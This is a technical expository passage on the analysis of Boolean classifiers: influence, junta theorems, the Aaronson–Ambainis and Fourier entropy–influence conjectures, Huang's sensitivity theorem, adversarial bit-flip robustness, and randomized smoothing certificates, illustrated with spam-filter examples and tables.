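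When coordinates can take more than two values, a small group may be able to force only one of the two answers. Let each of n coordinates take one of n values at random, and let the classifier answer 1 if none of them is 0. It answers 1 with probability about 37%. One coordinate can always force the answer 0, but no small group can force a 1, since all the coordinates outside it must avoid 0 by chance. Ehud Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small group can always force at least one of the two answers. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this with groups whose size is of order n/√(log n), however many values a coordinate can take. The result therefore covers pictures in many shades of grey as well as those in black and white.

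### Friedgut's junta theorem

Friedgut's theorem limits how many coordinates are needed to approximate a classifier with low total influence. As Filmus and Minzer (2026) state it in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, a classifier with total influence I agrees on at least a 1 − ε fraction of inputs with a junta that reads at most 2^(O(I/ε)) coordinates.

The hypercontractive inequality proves this too. Keep the coordinates with influence at least τ, of which there are at most I/τ. Let k = 2I/ε. At most ε/2 of the Fourier weight is on sets larger than k, because the average set size is I. The weight on smaller sets that contain a discarded coordinate is at most 3^(k−1) times the sum of the 3/2 powers of the discarded influences, so at most 3^(k−1) · √τ · I. Choose τ so that this bound equals ε/2. The remaining terms form a polynomial g in the kept coordinates, and the average of (f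 − g)² is at most ε. The sign of g is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, as in the learning method, so it can serve as the junta. It depends on at most I/τ = 4I³ · 9^(k−1)/ε² coordinates.

The bound does not depend on n. If a family of classifiers has total influence below some constant for every n, a fixed number of coordinates nearly determines the answer, however long the input is. That number can be enormous. For I = 2 and ε = 0.1, this proof gives more than 10^40 coordinates. The exponential growth in I is unavoidable, because the tribes function on m bits has total influence about ln m, and no junta that reads only a small fraction of those bits approximates it closely.

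Friedgut's theorem gives no useful bound for majority, because majority's total influence is about 0.8√n and the resulting limit on the junta's size is many times larger than n. Majority is in fact far from every small junta. On 1,001 bits, the best prediction from 101 of the voters is their own majority, which matches the full result about 60% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time takes about 90% of the voters. According to Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?*, the Kahn–Kalai–Linial and Friedgut theorems describe classifiers well when the total influence grows more slowly than log n, and are useless when it grows faster.

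Majority is also noise stable, so a classifier can withstand noise without relying on a few coordinates. By a theorem of Jean Bourgain, as stated by Filmus and Minzer, if the Fourier weight on sets of k or more bits is at most ε/√k, the classifier agrees with a junta on all but an O(ε) fraction of inputs, and the junta's size depends only on k and ε. For majority this weight is about 0.5/√k. A classifier whose weight on sets of k or more bits is well below majority's for some k must therefore be nearly a junta.

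### Rare words

Friedgut's theorem assumes that each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, but most words are absent from most messages. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains at least one of 1,000 words, and each word occurs independently in one message out of 1,000. The filter flags 63% of messages. If influence is measured by redrawing a bit from its own distribution, the filter's total influence stays bounded however long the list is. Yet checking any 300 of the words predicts the filter's output no better than assuming that it flags every message, which is wrong for 37% of messages.

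The same example, with n words of probability 1/n, appears in Liu and Meng (2026), *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*. Its answers depend on many words, but a single word is enough to justify each flag. More generally, Friedgut conjectured in 1999 that every monotone classifier with low total influence is close to an OR of short ANDs, whose length depends on the influence and the error but not on n or on how rare the bits are. Liu and Meng proved this with ANDs of up to 2^(O(I²/ε²)) bits. Filmus and Minzer, with a proof that ChatGPT 6 found, reduced this to 2^(O(I/ε)), which is the best possible. They also extended the result to classifiers that aren't monotone, where the approximation is a decision list, an ordered list of rules of the form "if all these words occur, give this answer", and the first matching rule decides.

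### Scores of low degree

The influence that Kahn, Kalai and Linial guarantee shrinks as n grows. For a bounded score of low degree there is a guarantee that does not shrink. Take a linear score w1x1 + … + wnxn that always lies between −1 and 1. The absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1, since some input makes all the terms positive. The variance V is the sum of the squared weights, which is at most the largest absolute weight times that sum. So some weight is at least V in absolute value, and its coordinate has influence at least V², however many coordinates there are. (For a score, influence is the mean square of the discrete derivative.)

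Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that something similar holds at every degree: a bounded score of degree d has a coordinate whose influence is at least a fixed power of V/d. For years the best general bounds were exponentially small in d. Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that some coordinate has influence at least

c · V^(5/2) / d^6,

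where c is about 0.00008. He works at the company Physical Superintelligence, and PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run. The proof assistant Lean has checked it.

The proof uses certificates. A certificate for an input is a set of its coordinates whose values alone determine the answer. If every input with answer −1 has a certificate of at most a coordinates, and every input with answer +1 has one of at most b, then some coordinate has influence at least Var[f]/(ab). In tribes on 15 bits, with five blocks of three, an all −1 block certifies −1, and one +1 from each block certifies +1, so a = 3 and b = 5. The bound is 0.067, and the true influence is 0.147. A filter whose every decision depends on only a few bits must therefore have some bit that matters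 fairly often. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives the shorter proof, which also uses certificates.

Scores need a graded version. At each input, give every coordinate a weight, so that any set of flips that moves the score by some amount has total weight at least that amount. The sum of the weights is the cost. Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David showed that for a score of degree d between −1 and 1, weights with cost at most about 4.9d² exist at every input. A classifier that compares the score with a threshold t can reuse these weights after dividing them by the distance from the score to t. As Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain, this gives the classifier itself a coordinate with influence at least

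4 · m₊ · m₋ / (4.9d²)²,

where m₊ is the average amount by which the score exceeds t, counted as 0 where it does not, and m₋ is the average amount by which it falls short. If both are 0.25, some coordinate has influence at least 0.01/d⁴, for any n. So a classifier cannot combine a bounded low-degree score, clear margins on both sides and negligible influence everywhere.

Without a margin, a low-degree score does not guarantee a coordinate with large influence. Majority, for example, thresholds the average of its n bits. This average is a degree-1 score between −1 and 1, but its typical magnitude is only about 1/√n. The theorem therefore guarantees an influence of only about 0.026/n, and the actual influences, about 0.8/√n, also tend to 0 as n grows. Any polynomial can be rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, but rescaling may shrink its typical values almost to 0. The theorem also gives no information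 about how few flips an adversary needs on a particular input.

Aaronson and Ambainis were interested in quantum computers. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after looking at its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits, with values between 0 and 1. An ordinary algorithm can estimate this probability on most inputs with only polynomially more looks, by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit and fixing its value. Aaronson (2026) stresses in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this has no effect on Shor's factoring algorithm, whose inputs are far from random. The same procedure predicts any bounded low-degree score from a few bits, chosen as it goes along, but Turturean's exponents are too large for practical use. For degree 2 and 10% tolerances, they give a bound of about 10^27 bits.

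### The Fourier entropy–influence conjecture

Total influence is the average size of a set of coordinates drawn with the squared Fourier coefficients as probabilities. Friedgut and Kalai asked in 1996 how unpredictable the set can be. Its entropy,

H[f] = Σ f̂(S)² · log2(1/f̂(S)²), summed over all sets S,

is roughly the number of bits needed on average to record which set came up. Listing k arbitrary coordinates out of n takes about k · log2 n bits. The Fourier entropy–influence conjecture is that the factor log2 n is unnecessary: there is a constant C such that H[f] ≤ C · I[f] for every Boolean classifier.

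| Classifier on 15 bits | Fourier entropy | Total influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 7.40 | 3.14 | 2.4 |
| Parity | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| AND | 0.0036 | 0.0009 | 3.9 |
| Tribes | 7.13 | 2.20 | 3.2 |

The dictator and parity each have a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, so their Fourier entropy is zero. Other classifiers have a larger ratio of entropy to influence than AND. *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026) cites constructions by Rani Hod showing that C must exceed 6.45, even for monotone classifiers.

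The conjecture would imply the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem almost immediately. If the entropy is at most C · I, some set has weight at least 2^(−C·I). In a balanced classifier this set is not empty, and every coordinate in it has influence at least 2^(−C·I). The rest of the proof uses the same two cases as before. The conjecture would also help with learning, because 2^(O(H/ε)) coefficients carry all but ε of the weight.

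The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when Paraashar and Saurabh reviewed its status. The best general bounds are weaker by a logarithmic factor. For example, Kelman and colleagues proved a version in which each set S is weighted by |S| · log(|S| + 1) instead of |S|. For majority, this gives a bound of order √n · log n instead of √n.

Shmalo (2026), in *Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions*, proved the conjecture for all linear threshold functions with C below 8.937, whatever the weights and the threshold. We can assume that all weights are positive, flipping the signs of some bits if necessary. If bit i is pivotal and a bit with a larger weight changes from −1 to +1, the score rises by at least as much as bit i could have raised it, so the answer is +1 whatever value bit i takes, and bit i is no longer pivotal. So among the settings of the q heavier bits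 that leave i pivotal, with the lighter bits fixed, no setting can be turned into another by only changing −1s to +1s. By Sperner's theorem, such a collection contains at most a share 1/√(q + 1) of all settings. From this Shmalo shows that a random set that contains i usually contains many heavier bits too, so recording i takes little information. For any Boolean combination of m linear classifiers, such as a rule that flags a message when at least k of m filters do, he proves the conjecture's inequality with C replaced by 11.3 + 3.4 · log2 m.

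## Random noise compared with an adversary who chooses the flips

Random noise flips bits without regard to the input, while an adversary reads the input before choosing which bits to flip. Whether the adversary succeeds depends on the adversarial distance, which is the smallest number of flips that changes the classifier's answer. The adversarial risk at budget k is the fraction of all inputs whose adversarial distance is at most k. Adversarial distance and risk both compare the new answer with the old one, as influence does, so total influence should give some information about them.

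### What total influence guarantees

With a budget of one flip, the adversary succeeds at exactly those inputs that have at least one pivotal coordinate. The average number of pivotal coordinates is I[f], and no input has more than n of them, so

I[f]/n ≤ adversarial risk at budget 1 ≤ I[f].

Parity attains the lower limit and a dictator attains the upper one. The upper limit is informative only if I[f] is below 1. Every balanced classifier has a total influence of at least 1, so its total influence never rules out that an adversary can change its answer on every input with one chosen flip.

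The effect of random flips is easier to bound. A single random flip changes the answer with probability I[f]/n, so k random flips change it with probability at most k · I[f]/n. The argument is the same one that bounded noise sensitivity by δ · I[f]. For majority on 1,001 bits and ten flips, this bound is 25%, and the actual probability is about 6%. An adversary who picks the ten flips changes the answer on 47% of inputs.

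| Classifier on 1,001 bits | Total influence | Answers changed by noise at rate 0.01 | By one chosen flip | By ten chosen flips | Mean adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 500.5 |
| Dictator | 1 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Tribes, 143 blocks of seven | 5.14 | 4.8% | 69% | 100% | 1.44 |
| Majority | 25.3 | 6.3% | 5% | 47% | 13.1 |
| Parity | 1,001 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

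Total influence orders these classifiers correctly for noise at this rate, but it is a very poor measure of robustness against an adversary. The dictator has the lowest total influence a balanced classifier can have, yet an adversary can always change its output with one flip. Majority has 25 times as much total influence, and changing its output takes 13 flips on average. Tribes lies between them in total influence but is almost as easy to attack as the dictator, because an adversary usually only has to break one or two complete blocks or complete a block that is one −1 short.

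For majority, total influence and average adversarial distance both rise as voters are added, because larger electorates typically have larger margins. If the ±1 bits sum to m, the adversary must flip (|m| + 1)/2 of them to change the output. The average of |m| is majority's total influence I, so the mean adversarial distance is (I + 1)/2.

AND fails in a different way. Diochnos and colleagues calculate its mean adversarial distance as n/2 + 2^−n, because a random string has about n/2 bits to turn into −1 before the answer changes. The 2^−n term comes from the single input with the answer −1, where any one flip is enough. A spammer who wants to escape an AND filter starts from that input, so one flip is enough for them. The average of 500.5 flips applies to the opposite task of getting an innocent message flagged.

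### Where majority's total influence comes from

All of majority's total influence comes from near-ties. On 1,001 bits, these are the inputs that split 501 to 500, which make up about 5% of all inputs and have 501 pivotal coordinates each. Each near-tie therefore contributes 501 times to total influence, although an adversary with one flip can use only one of its pivotal coordinates.

The average of √s(f,x) gives less weight to such extreme inputs. Chang and colleagues call it the Boolean surface area, BSA[f], and it is also known as the Talagrand boundary. BSA[f] is at most √I[f], since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. On 1,001 bits, it is 1 for a dictator, 1.13 for majority, 1.87 for tribes and 31.6 for parity.

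Surface area and total influence together locate the share of inputs that one flip can change. At an input with a pivotal coordinate, √s is at least 1, so the share is at most BSA[f]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the other side:

BSA[f]²/I[f] ≤ adversarial risk at budget 1.

For majority, the left side equals the true share, 5%, because all boundary inputs have the same sensitivity. For tribes, the left side is 68% and the true share is 69%. A large total influence with a small surface area therefore indicates a few extremely fragile inputs, while similar values of the two indicate mild fragility almost everywhere.

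The surface area of a linear threshold function is at most of order √(log n), and weights of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on reach this order.

Chang and colleagues prove their bound for polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree by first limiting how many inputs have high sensitivity. They use a lemma by Kabanets, Kane and Lu: if a random 1/t fraction of the bits is left free and the rest are set at random, a low-degree threshold function almost always becomes nearly constant, with exceptions of probability about 1/√t up to logarithmic factors. An input with t pivotal coordinates has a good chance that at least one of them is free, and a nearly constant classifier has few inputs with a pivotal free bit. So the share of inputs with t or more pivotal coordinates is at most about 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors. Summing over all t then bounds the surface area by a power of log n.

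A small surface area doesn't make a classifier safe from an adversary. It limits how many inputs can have many pivotal coordinates, but an adversary needs only one. The dictator, for example, has a smaller surface area than majority, yet every input to it has a pivotal coordinate.

### Why no balanced classifier does better than majority

Majority has the largest total influence of all monotone classifiers. When n is odd, it is also the hardest balanced classifier to attack at every budget. The second fact follows from Lawrence Harper's 1966 theorem about neighbourhoods on the cube. The theorem considers a set A of strings, enlarged by adding every string within k flips of it. Among all sets A of a given size, the enlarged set is smallest when A is a Hamming ball, meaning all strings within some fixed distance of one string.

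Let A be the set of inputs with answer +1. The adversary can turn a −1 into a +1 exactly at the inputs that enlarging A adds. For majority, the inputs with answer +1 form a ball around the all +1 string, and those with answer −1 form a ball around the all −1 string. Both enlargements are therefore as small as possible for a balanced classifier, so majority has the lowest adversarial risk such a classifier can have.

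For any balanced classifier on 1,001 uniformly random bits, an adversary can change at least 47% of the answers by choosing ten bits to flip, and at least 95% by choosing 31. On such inputs, these limits apply to every defence, including averaging the answers over noisy copies of the input. With a million bits, the adversary needs at most 399 flips on average to change the answer, or 0.04% of the bits.

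An adversary who sees the votes can make majority output −1 on 95% of inputs with at most 27 flips. An attacker who must choose the positions in advance has to control 51 votes to do the same, since about half of those votes would have been −1 anyway.

### From changed answers to wrong answers

Diochnos and colleagues use the same geometry to bound how easily an adversary can make a classifier wrong. They prefer a definition in which an attack counts only if it makes the classifier wrong about the altered input.

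Let E be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be its share of all inputs under the uniform distribution. An adversary with r flips succeeds at every input within r flips of E. By the theorem on neighbourhoods, expanding E by one flip adds at least as many inputs as expanding a ball of the same size. By induction, the share of inputs the adversary can attack is at least the share covered by a ball that starts at share μ and grows by r in radius.

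What remains is to measure balls. The number of −1s in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A ball that holds 1% of all strings reaches out to about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is 1.17√n short of the middle. Growing it by 1.17√n flips makes it cover half of the cube, and another 1.17√n takes it to 99%. These are the values for large n, and direct calculations at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits agree with them. For every n, a cruder estimate of the tail gives the guarantee

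r ≤ √(n · ln(1/μ)/2)

for raising the risk from μ to 1/2, which is 1.52√n flips when μ is 0.01.

If a filter over 10,000 words misjudges 1% of uniformly random inputs, then half of all inputs can be turned into errors with at most about 117 well-chosen word changes each. The average number of changes needed, taken over all starting inputs, is at most about the same. Better accuracy helps little. At an error rate of one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower, the limiting figure is 2.4√n, only about twice as many changes. The theorem shows only that the misjudged inputs exist, and the paper points out that finding them may take an infeasible amount of computing.

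### How much depends on the uniform distribution

The argument counts strings, so it applies only if every string is equally likely. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds do not cover the distributions of images, voices or other data of practical interest.

The conclusion could fail for other input distributions. Suppose 99% of messages are in one language and 1% in another that shares no words with it, and a filter misjudges every message in the second language and nothing else. The error rate is 1%, but an adversary who wants to turn a correctly judged message into an error has to translate it, which may take hundreds of flips. On the uniform cube, any set containing 1% of the inputs is within a few multiples of √n flips of half the cube, so the errors can't be isolated in this way.

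Real inputs can also be closer to the boundary than random ones. In the digit network mentioned earlier, the average adversarial distance was smaller for the test pictures than for all possible pictures. So the estimates of 13 flips for majority and 1.17√n flips for errors may each be too high or too low for a classifier on real data.

### How much depends on the definition

The choice of definition can change the answer severalfold, even for one simple rule. Diochnos and colleagues studied filters that take the AND of some of the words, where the true rule is also an AND. One of their learning algorithms, FIND-S, starts from the AND of all the words and drops a word whenever a positive example lacks it. They ran it on 100 words with 7,243 random examples.

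If the true rule requires 20 of the 100 words, only about one random message in a million contains them all, so the algorithm almost certainly sees no positive example and keeps all 100 words. The resulting filter has an error rate of about one in a million. Changing its answer on a random message takes about 50 flips, since about half the 100 words are missing. An adversary can make it wrong with only about 10 flips by adding the missing words from the true list of 20. The message is then positive, but the filter still labels it negative because it also requires the other 80 words.

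A score based on changed answers therefore makes this filter look five times as robust as it is. In the paper, a perfect classifier has infinite robustness under the definition based on errors.

### When examples are enough to learn a robust classifier

Could a better algorithm have learned the 20-word rule? In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) study which rules a program can learn robustly from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n. They too count an attack as successful when it produces a real error. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have studied this definition much less than the one that keeps the original label throughout the neighbourhood.

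Their first result is that no non-trivial class of rules is robustly learnable if the learner must cope with any distribution of inputs, even when the adversary can flip only one bit. Suppose two candidate rules agree on a message x but disagree on y, which differs from x in one bit, and suppose x is the only message that ever arrives. Ordinary learning is trivial, because one example settles the answer on x. But no number of examples can show which rule is right on y. The adversary can flip one bit of x to produce y, and whatever the classifier answers there will be wrong under one of the two rules.

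When inputs are uniformly random, a program can robustly learn the AND of an unknown set of words if the adversary can flip on the order of log n inputs, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n. Learning succeeds in the first case whether the AND is short or long. If it has on the order of log n words, it is true often enough that the learner sees positive examples and can identify the rule. If it is much longer, a random message almost always lacks more of its words than the adversary can add, so the adversary can almost never make it true.

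When the adversary can make more than log n flips, some rules have positive examples that are too rare for the learner to see but still within the adversary's reach. Suppose the rule is an AND of 40 words and the adversary can make 20 flips. Only about one in 10^12 random messages is positive, so the learner has almost nothing to learn from. Yet 56% of random messages lack at most 20 of the 40 words, and the adversary can make any of them positive by adding the missing words. The rule is still easy to learn in the ordinary sense, because a filter that never flags anything is wrong on only about one random message in 10^12.

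ANDs are among the simplest classifiers and their influences are tiny, so small total influence does not make the true rule robustly learnable. The 2019 paper also proves that robust learning on the cube can be computationally hard, a separate obstacle from the number of examples needed.

### Measures of the worst input

An average over inputs can be low even when one input is fragile, as with AND. Complexity theorists have long used measures that depend only on the worst input, such as the maximum sensitivity s(f), which is the largest number of pivotal coordinates at any input.

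Two flips together can change a classifier's answer even when neither does so alone. *Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2026) studies a classifier that arranges its bits in a ring, counts the runs of four consecutive 1s, and answers whether the count is odd. On eight bits, the input 11110011 has six 1s in a row around the ring, which contain three overlapping runs of four. Flipping any one bit other than the third or eighth makes the count even and changes the answer. Flipping only the third or only the eighth leaves one run and the same answer, but flipping both leaves no runs and changes the answer.

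Block sensitivity also counts these joint attacks. A block is sensitive at x if flipping all its bits together changes the answer, and the block sensitivity at x is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. In the ring example it is seven, from six single bits and one pair. The maximum over all inputs is bs(f). The paper proves that, for every q, a ring of 6q + 2 bits has maximum sensitivity 6q and block sensitivity 6q + 1.

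The certificate size at x is the number of coordinates in its smallest certificate. At every input,

sensitivity ≤ block sensitivity ≤ certificate size.

The first inequality holds because a pivotal coordinate is a sensitive block of size one. The second holds because the answer cannot change while the certificate's bits stay fixed, so every sensitive block must contain at least one of those bits. Sensitive blocks that don't overlap contain different bits, so there can be no more of them than there are bits in the certificate.

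All three maxima are equal for each of the five example classifiers. On 1,001 bits they are 1 for the dictator, 143 for tribes, 501 for majority, and 1,001 for both parity and AND, although parity has this sensitivity at every input and AND at only one. A maximum can therefore be as misleading as an average about how often things go wrong.

### Huang's theorem

Researchers knew by the early 1990s that block sensitivity, certificate size and the degree of the classifier's polynomial bound one another up to fixed powers. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2011), in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, surveyed the long effort to decide whether maximum sensitivity belongs to the same group. Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, ranks the question among the most frustrating in combinatorics, because it resembled statements with five-line proofs. Hao Huang settled it in 2019 with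 a six-page preprint. He proved that

s(f) ≥ √deg(f).

Degree here means the degree of the Fourier expansion, so majority on 1,001 bits has degree 1,001 even though a linear score computes the answer. The bound is tight, since an OR of 32 ANDs of 32 bits each has degree 1,024 and maximum sensitivity 32.

The proof begins by fixing all the bits outside one term of the highest degree. This cannot raise the sensitivity, and it leaves a classifier f whose polynomial contains the product of all its n bits. Multiplying f by parity gives a classifier g. The average of g is the nonzero coefficient of that product, so g takes one of its two values on more than half of the corners. Parity changes along every edge, so f changes along an edge exactly when g does not. The sensitivity of f at a corner is therefore the number of neighbours with the same value of g.

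It is now enough to show that any set H of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least √n neighbours in H. Huang did this using a matrix with a row and a column for each corner and an entry of +1 or −1 for each edge, with signs chosen so that every square face of the cube has an odd number of −1s. Two corners at distance 2 are joined by two paths through a square, and the contributions of these paths to the squared matrix cancel. The squared matrix is then n times the identity, so every eigenvalue of the original matrix is √n or −√n, and half of them are √n.

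The vectors that are zero outside H form a space of more than half the full dimension, so some nonzero vector v in it is also an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue √n. At the corner where v's entry is largest in absolute value, multiplying v by the matrix gives a signed sum of the entries at neighbouring corners, which must equal √n times the entry at that corner. Each neighbour contributes at most the largest absolute value, and neighbours outside H contribute nothing, so at least √n neighbours lie in H.

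Unless the classifier is constant, an adversary can change its answer on any input with at most deg(f) flips. To see this, pick an input x and rewrite the polynomial for f using variables that are 1 for flipped bits and 0 for the others. At x, only the constant term remains. Among the other terms with nonzero coefficients, take one with the fewest variables and flip exactly its bits. That term now adds its coefficient, and every other nonconstant term is still 0 because it contains an unflipped bit, so the answer changes.

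Since deg(f) is at most s(f)², an adversary can change the answer of a nonconstant classifier with at most s pivotal coordinates at every input by choosing at most s² flips, whatever the input and however many bits it has. A designer who wants even one input to withstand many chosen flips must therefore accept many pivotal coordinates at some input. For example, if an input withstands every combination of 100 or fewer flips, the classifier's degree is at least 101, so some input, possibly a different one, has at least 11 pivotal coordinates.

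A classifier of degree d has at most d² pivotal coordinates at any input. Epoch AI's *Sensitivity versus Degree for Boolean Multilinear Polynomials* reports that recent work has lowered this limit by a constant factor of about 0.83. It also gives a construction whose sensitivity is about d^1.63.

### Sensitivity and block sensitivity

Huang's theorem, combined with an older result that bs(f) ≤ deg(f)², gives bs(f) ≤ s(f)⁴. How far bs(f) can exceed s(f) matters here because it measures how many separate attacks can exist on a classifier that appears robust to single flips.

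David Rubinstein found the first quadratic gap between sensitivity and block sensitivity. A small version of his classifier is a spam filter that uses 100 words, divided into ten topics of five pairs each. It flags a message if, in at least one topic, both words of one pair appear and no other words from that topic do. The sensitivity is 10, meaning that no message has more than ten pivotal words. The empty message has no pivotal words, but an adversary can get it flagged by adding any one of the 50 pairs. These pairs don't overlap, and the block sensitivity is 50, which is half the square of the sensitivity.

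Noise that flips each bit with probability 0.01 changes the filter's answer on the empty message about 0.5% of the time. An adversary needs to flip only two bits to change that answer, and 50 different pairs work.

Andris Ambainis and Xiaoming Sun later raised the ratio from 1/2 to about 2/3, where it stayed for years. A ratio above 1 would have been a breakthrough, because repeatedly composing such a classifier with itself would have made the gap grow faster than the square of the sensitivity. In February 2026, *On Condensation of Block Sensitivity, Certificate Complexity and the AND (and OR)* still used functions like Rubinstein's as its example of the separation. That autumn, OpenAI's internal model found a superquadratic separation, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists among its results. Block sensitivity can therefore grow faster than the square of sensitivity, though never faster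 than the fourth power.

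## Making decisions flip less by averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing can make a classifier's decisions more stable. It creates many noisy copies of the input x by flipping each bit with probability δ, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. It works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers.

Let the score at x be the fraction of noisy copies of x that f classifies as +1. The score equals (1 + Tf(x))/2, where T is the noise operator, and the smoothed classifier outputs the sign of Tf(x).

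### The score and the decision

Since T multiplies the Fourier coefficient of a set S by ρ^|S|, with ρ = 1 − 2δ, smoothing shrinks each coordinate's influence on the score, and most of all the part that comes from large sets:

Inf_i[Tf] = Σ ρ^(2|S|) · f̂(S)² ≤ ρ² · Inf_i[f], summed over the sets S that contain i.

| Classifier on 15 bits | Total influence of f | Total influence of Tf, δ = 0.1 | Answers that smoothing changes, δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.45 |
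|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 0.64 | none | none |
| Majority | 3.14 | 0.57 | none | none |
| Parity | 15 | 0.019 | none | none |
| AND | 0.0009 | 0.00004 | 1 of 32,768 | 1 of 32,768 |
| Tribes | 2.20 | 0.73 | none | 26% |

Smoothing can flatten a classifier's score without making its decisions steadier. For parity, smoothing reduces the total influence of the score to almost nothing, but Tf is ρ^15 times parity, so it has the same sign as parity everywhere. The smoothed classifier is therefore still parity, and flipping any one coordinate still changes its answer. Smoothing does make AND's decisions steadier. AND answers −1 on only one input, and it answers +1 on most noisy copies of that input, so the smoothed classifier always answers +1.

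In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same smoothed classifier by looking for the best guess at f(x) when only a noisy copy of x is available. For parity, and for majority on an odd number of bits, the best guess is f applied to the noisy copy, but this isn't true of most classifiers. If coin tosses set the labels and n is large, smoothing reduces the average total influence from n/2 to about 0.43n at δ = 0.1 and 0.30n at δ = 0.25. Peters and colleagues found no exception among 3,200 random classifiers that read 5 to 8 bits, but they point out that exceptions exist.

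Smoothing changes a classifier's answer only where at least half of an input's noisy copies get a different answer, so it changes at most a fraction 2 · NS_δ[f] of the answers, where NS_δ[f] is the classifier's noise sensitivity. By Peres's theorem, this bound is small for linear threshold functions at low noise. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) uses the same fact to replace the original classifier with the smoothed score.

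### A simple guarantee

Noise at rate δ has an equivalent description: keep each bit with probability ρ, and otherwise replace it with a fresh coin toss. Suppose an adversary flips bit i before the noise is applied. If the coin toss replaces that bit, the adversary's flip has no effect. The flip can matter only if the noise keeps the bit, so it moves the score by at most ρ, and r flips move it by at most rρ. The decision is therefore safe against r flips if

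rρ < the distance of the score from 1/2.

With ρ = 0.1, a score of 0.95 is 0.45 above the 0.5 threshold, so flipping any four bits cannot change the decision. This holds for any classifier and any number of input bits.

Averaging this way requires very heavy noise. Since the distance is at most 1/2, tolerating even one flip requires ρ < 1/2, which means flipping more than a quarter of the bits on average. In the example, δ is 0.45, so a noisy copy is close to a random string. The score for parity on 15 bits then differs from 1/2 by 5 × 10^−16. It would take about 10^30 noisy copies to tell which side of 1/2 the score is on, and with any realistic number the smoothed answer is essentially random.

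Majority degrades less. On 1,001 bits with δ = 0.45, a single noisy copy gives the wrong result for 47% of random inputs, while a vote over 1,001 copies is wrong for about 12%. But few inputs get a guarantee. The score reaches 0.95 only when the bits split about 760 to 241 or more unevenly, which essentially never happens for a random input.

### The worst classifier with a given score

The simple guarantee is also far too cautious. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise on continuous inputs, and *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) did the same for discrete inputs. Both guarantees come from finding how low the score at an altered input x′ can be when all we know about the classifier is its score at x.

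Take one flipped bit, and suppose the classifier gives the wrong answer on a share 1 − p of the noisy copies of x. A string whose disputed bit agrees with x′ is (1 − δ)/δ times as likely to be a copy of x′ as a copy of x. In the worst case, all the wrong answers fall on such strings, so the share of wrong answers at x′ is at most

(1 − p) · (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.1 and p = 0.95, this is 5% times 9, or 45%. The majority is still right, so the decision is safe against any single flip, at a noise rate where the simple rule gives no guarantee. It isn't safe against two flips, because strings that agree with x′ on both flipped bits make up 1% of the copies of x and 81% of the copies of x′, and the classifier may be wrong on all of them.

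For more flips, the recipe is to sort the strings by how much more likely they are under x′ than under x, and to place the wrong answers on them in that order until their share is used up. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement is worse. Only the r disputed bits affect the order, so for bits the worst classifier is a vote among exactly those r coordinates. When r is large, the normal approximation gives the condition

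r < (1 − ρ²) · z² / (4ρ²),

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the score (1.645 for 0.95). At ρ = 0.1 this allows about 67 flips instead of four.

The gain comes from a limit on influence. The simple rule assumes that every flipped bit pushes the answer the same way on every noisy copy. By Parseval's identity, r bits with equal single-bit coefficients can each have a coefficient of at most 1/√r, so together they move the score by an amount of order ρ√r rather than ρr.

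Even 67 is cautious for most classifiers. For majority on 1,001 bits, an input that splits 760 to 241 has a score of 0.95, and changing its answer takes 260 flips. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes the certificate as a function of the score alone, so it applies to every classifier but can't be larger for one that is more robust than its score guarantees.

### Certified pictures, molecules and words

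Lee and colleagues tested their certificates on black-and-white handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 labels. They trained each network on noisy inputs to keep its scores high. They estimated each score from 100,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee is statistical, with 99.9% confidence per input. The table gives the share of test pictures that the smoothed network classifies correctly and that are certified against r changes. A change flips one pixel in a digit, or sets one colour value of one pixel in a photograph to any value.

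| Changes r | Digits, certified | Digits, exhaustive search | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 53.9% | not done | 33.8% |
| 5 | 35.7% | not done | 23.4% |
| 7 | 9.7% | not done | 17.6% |

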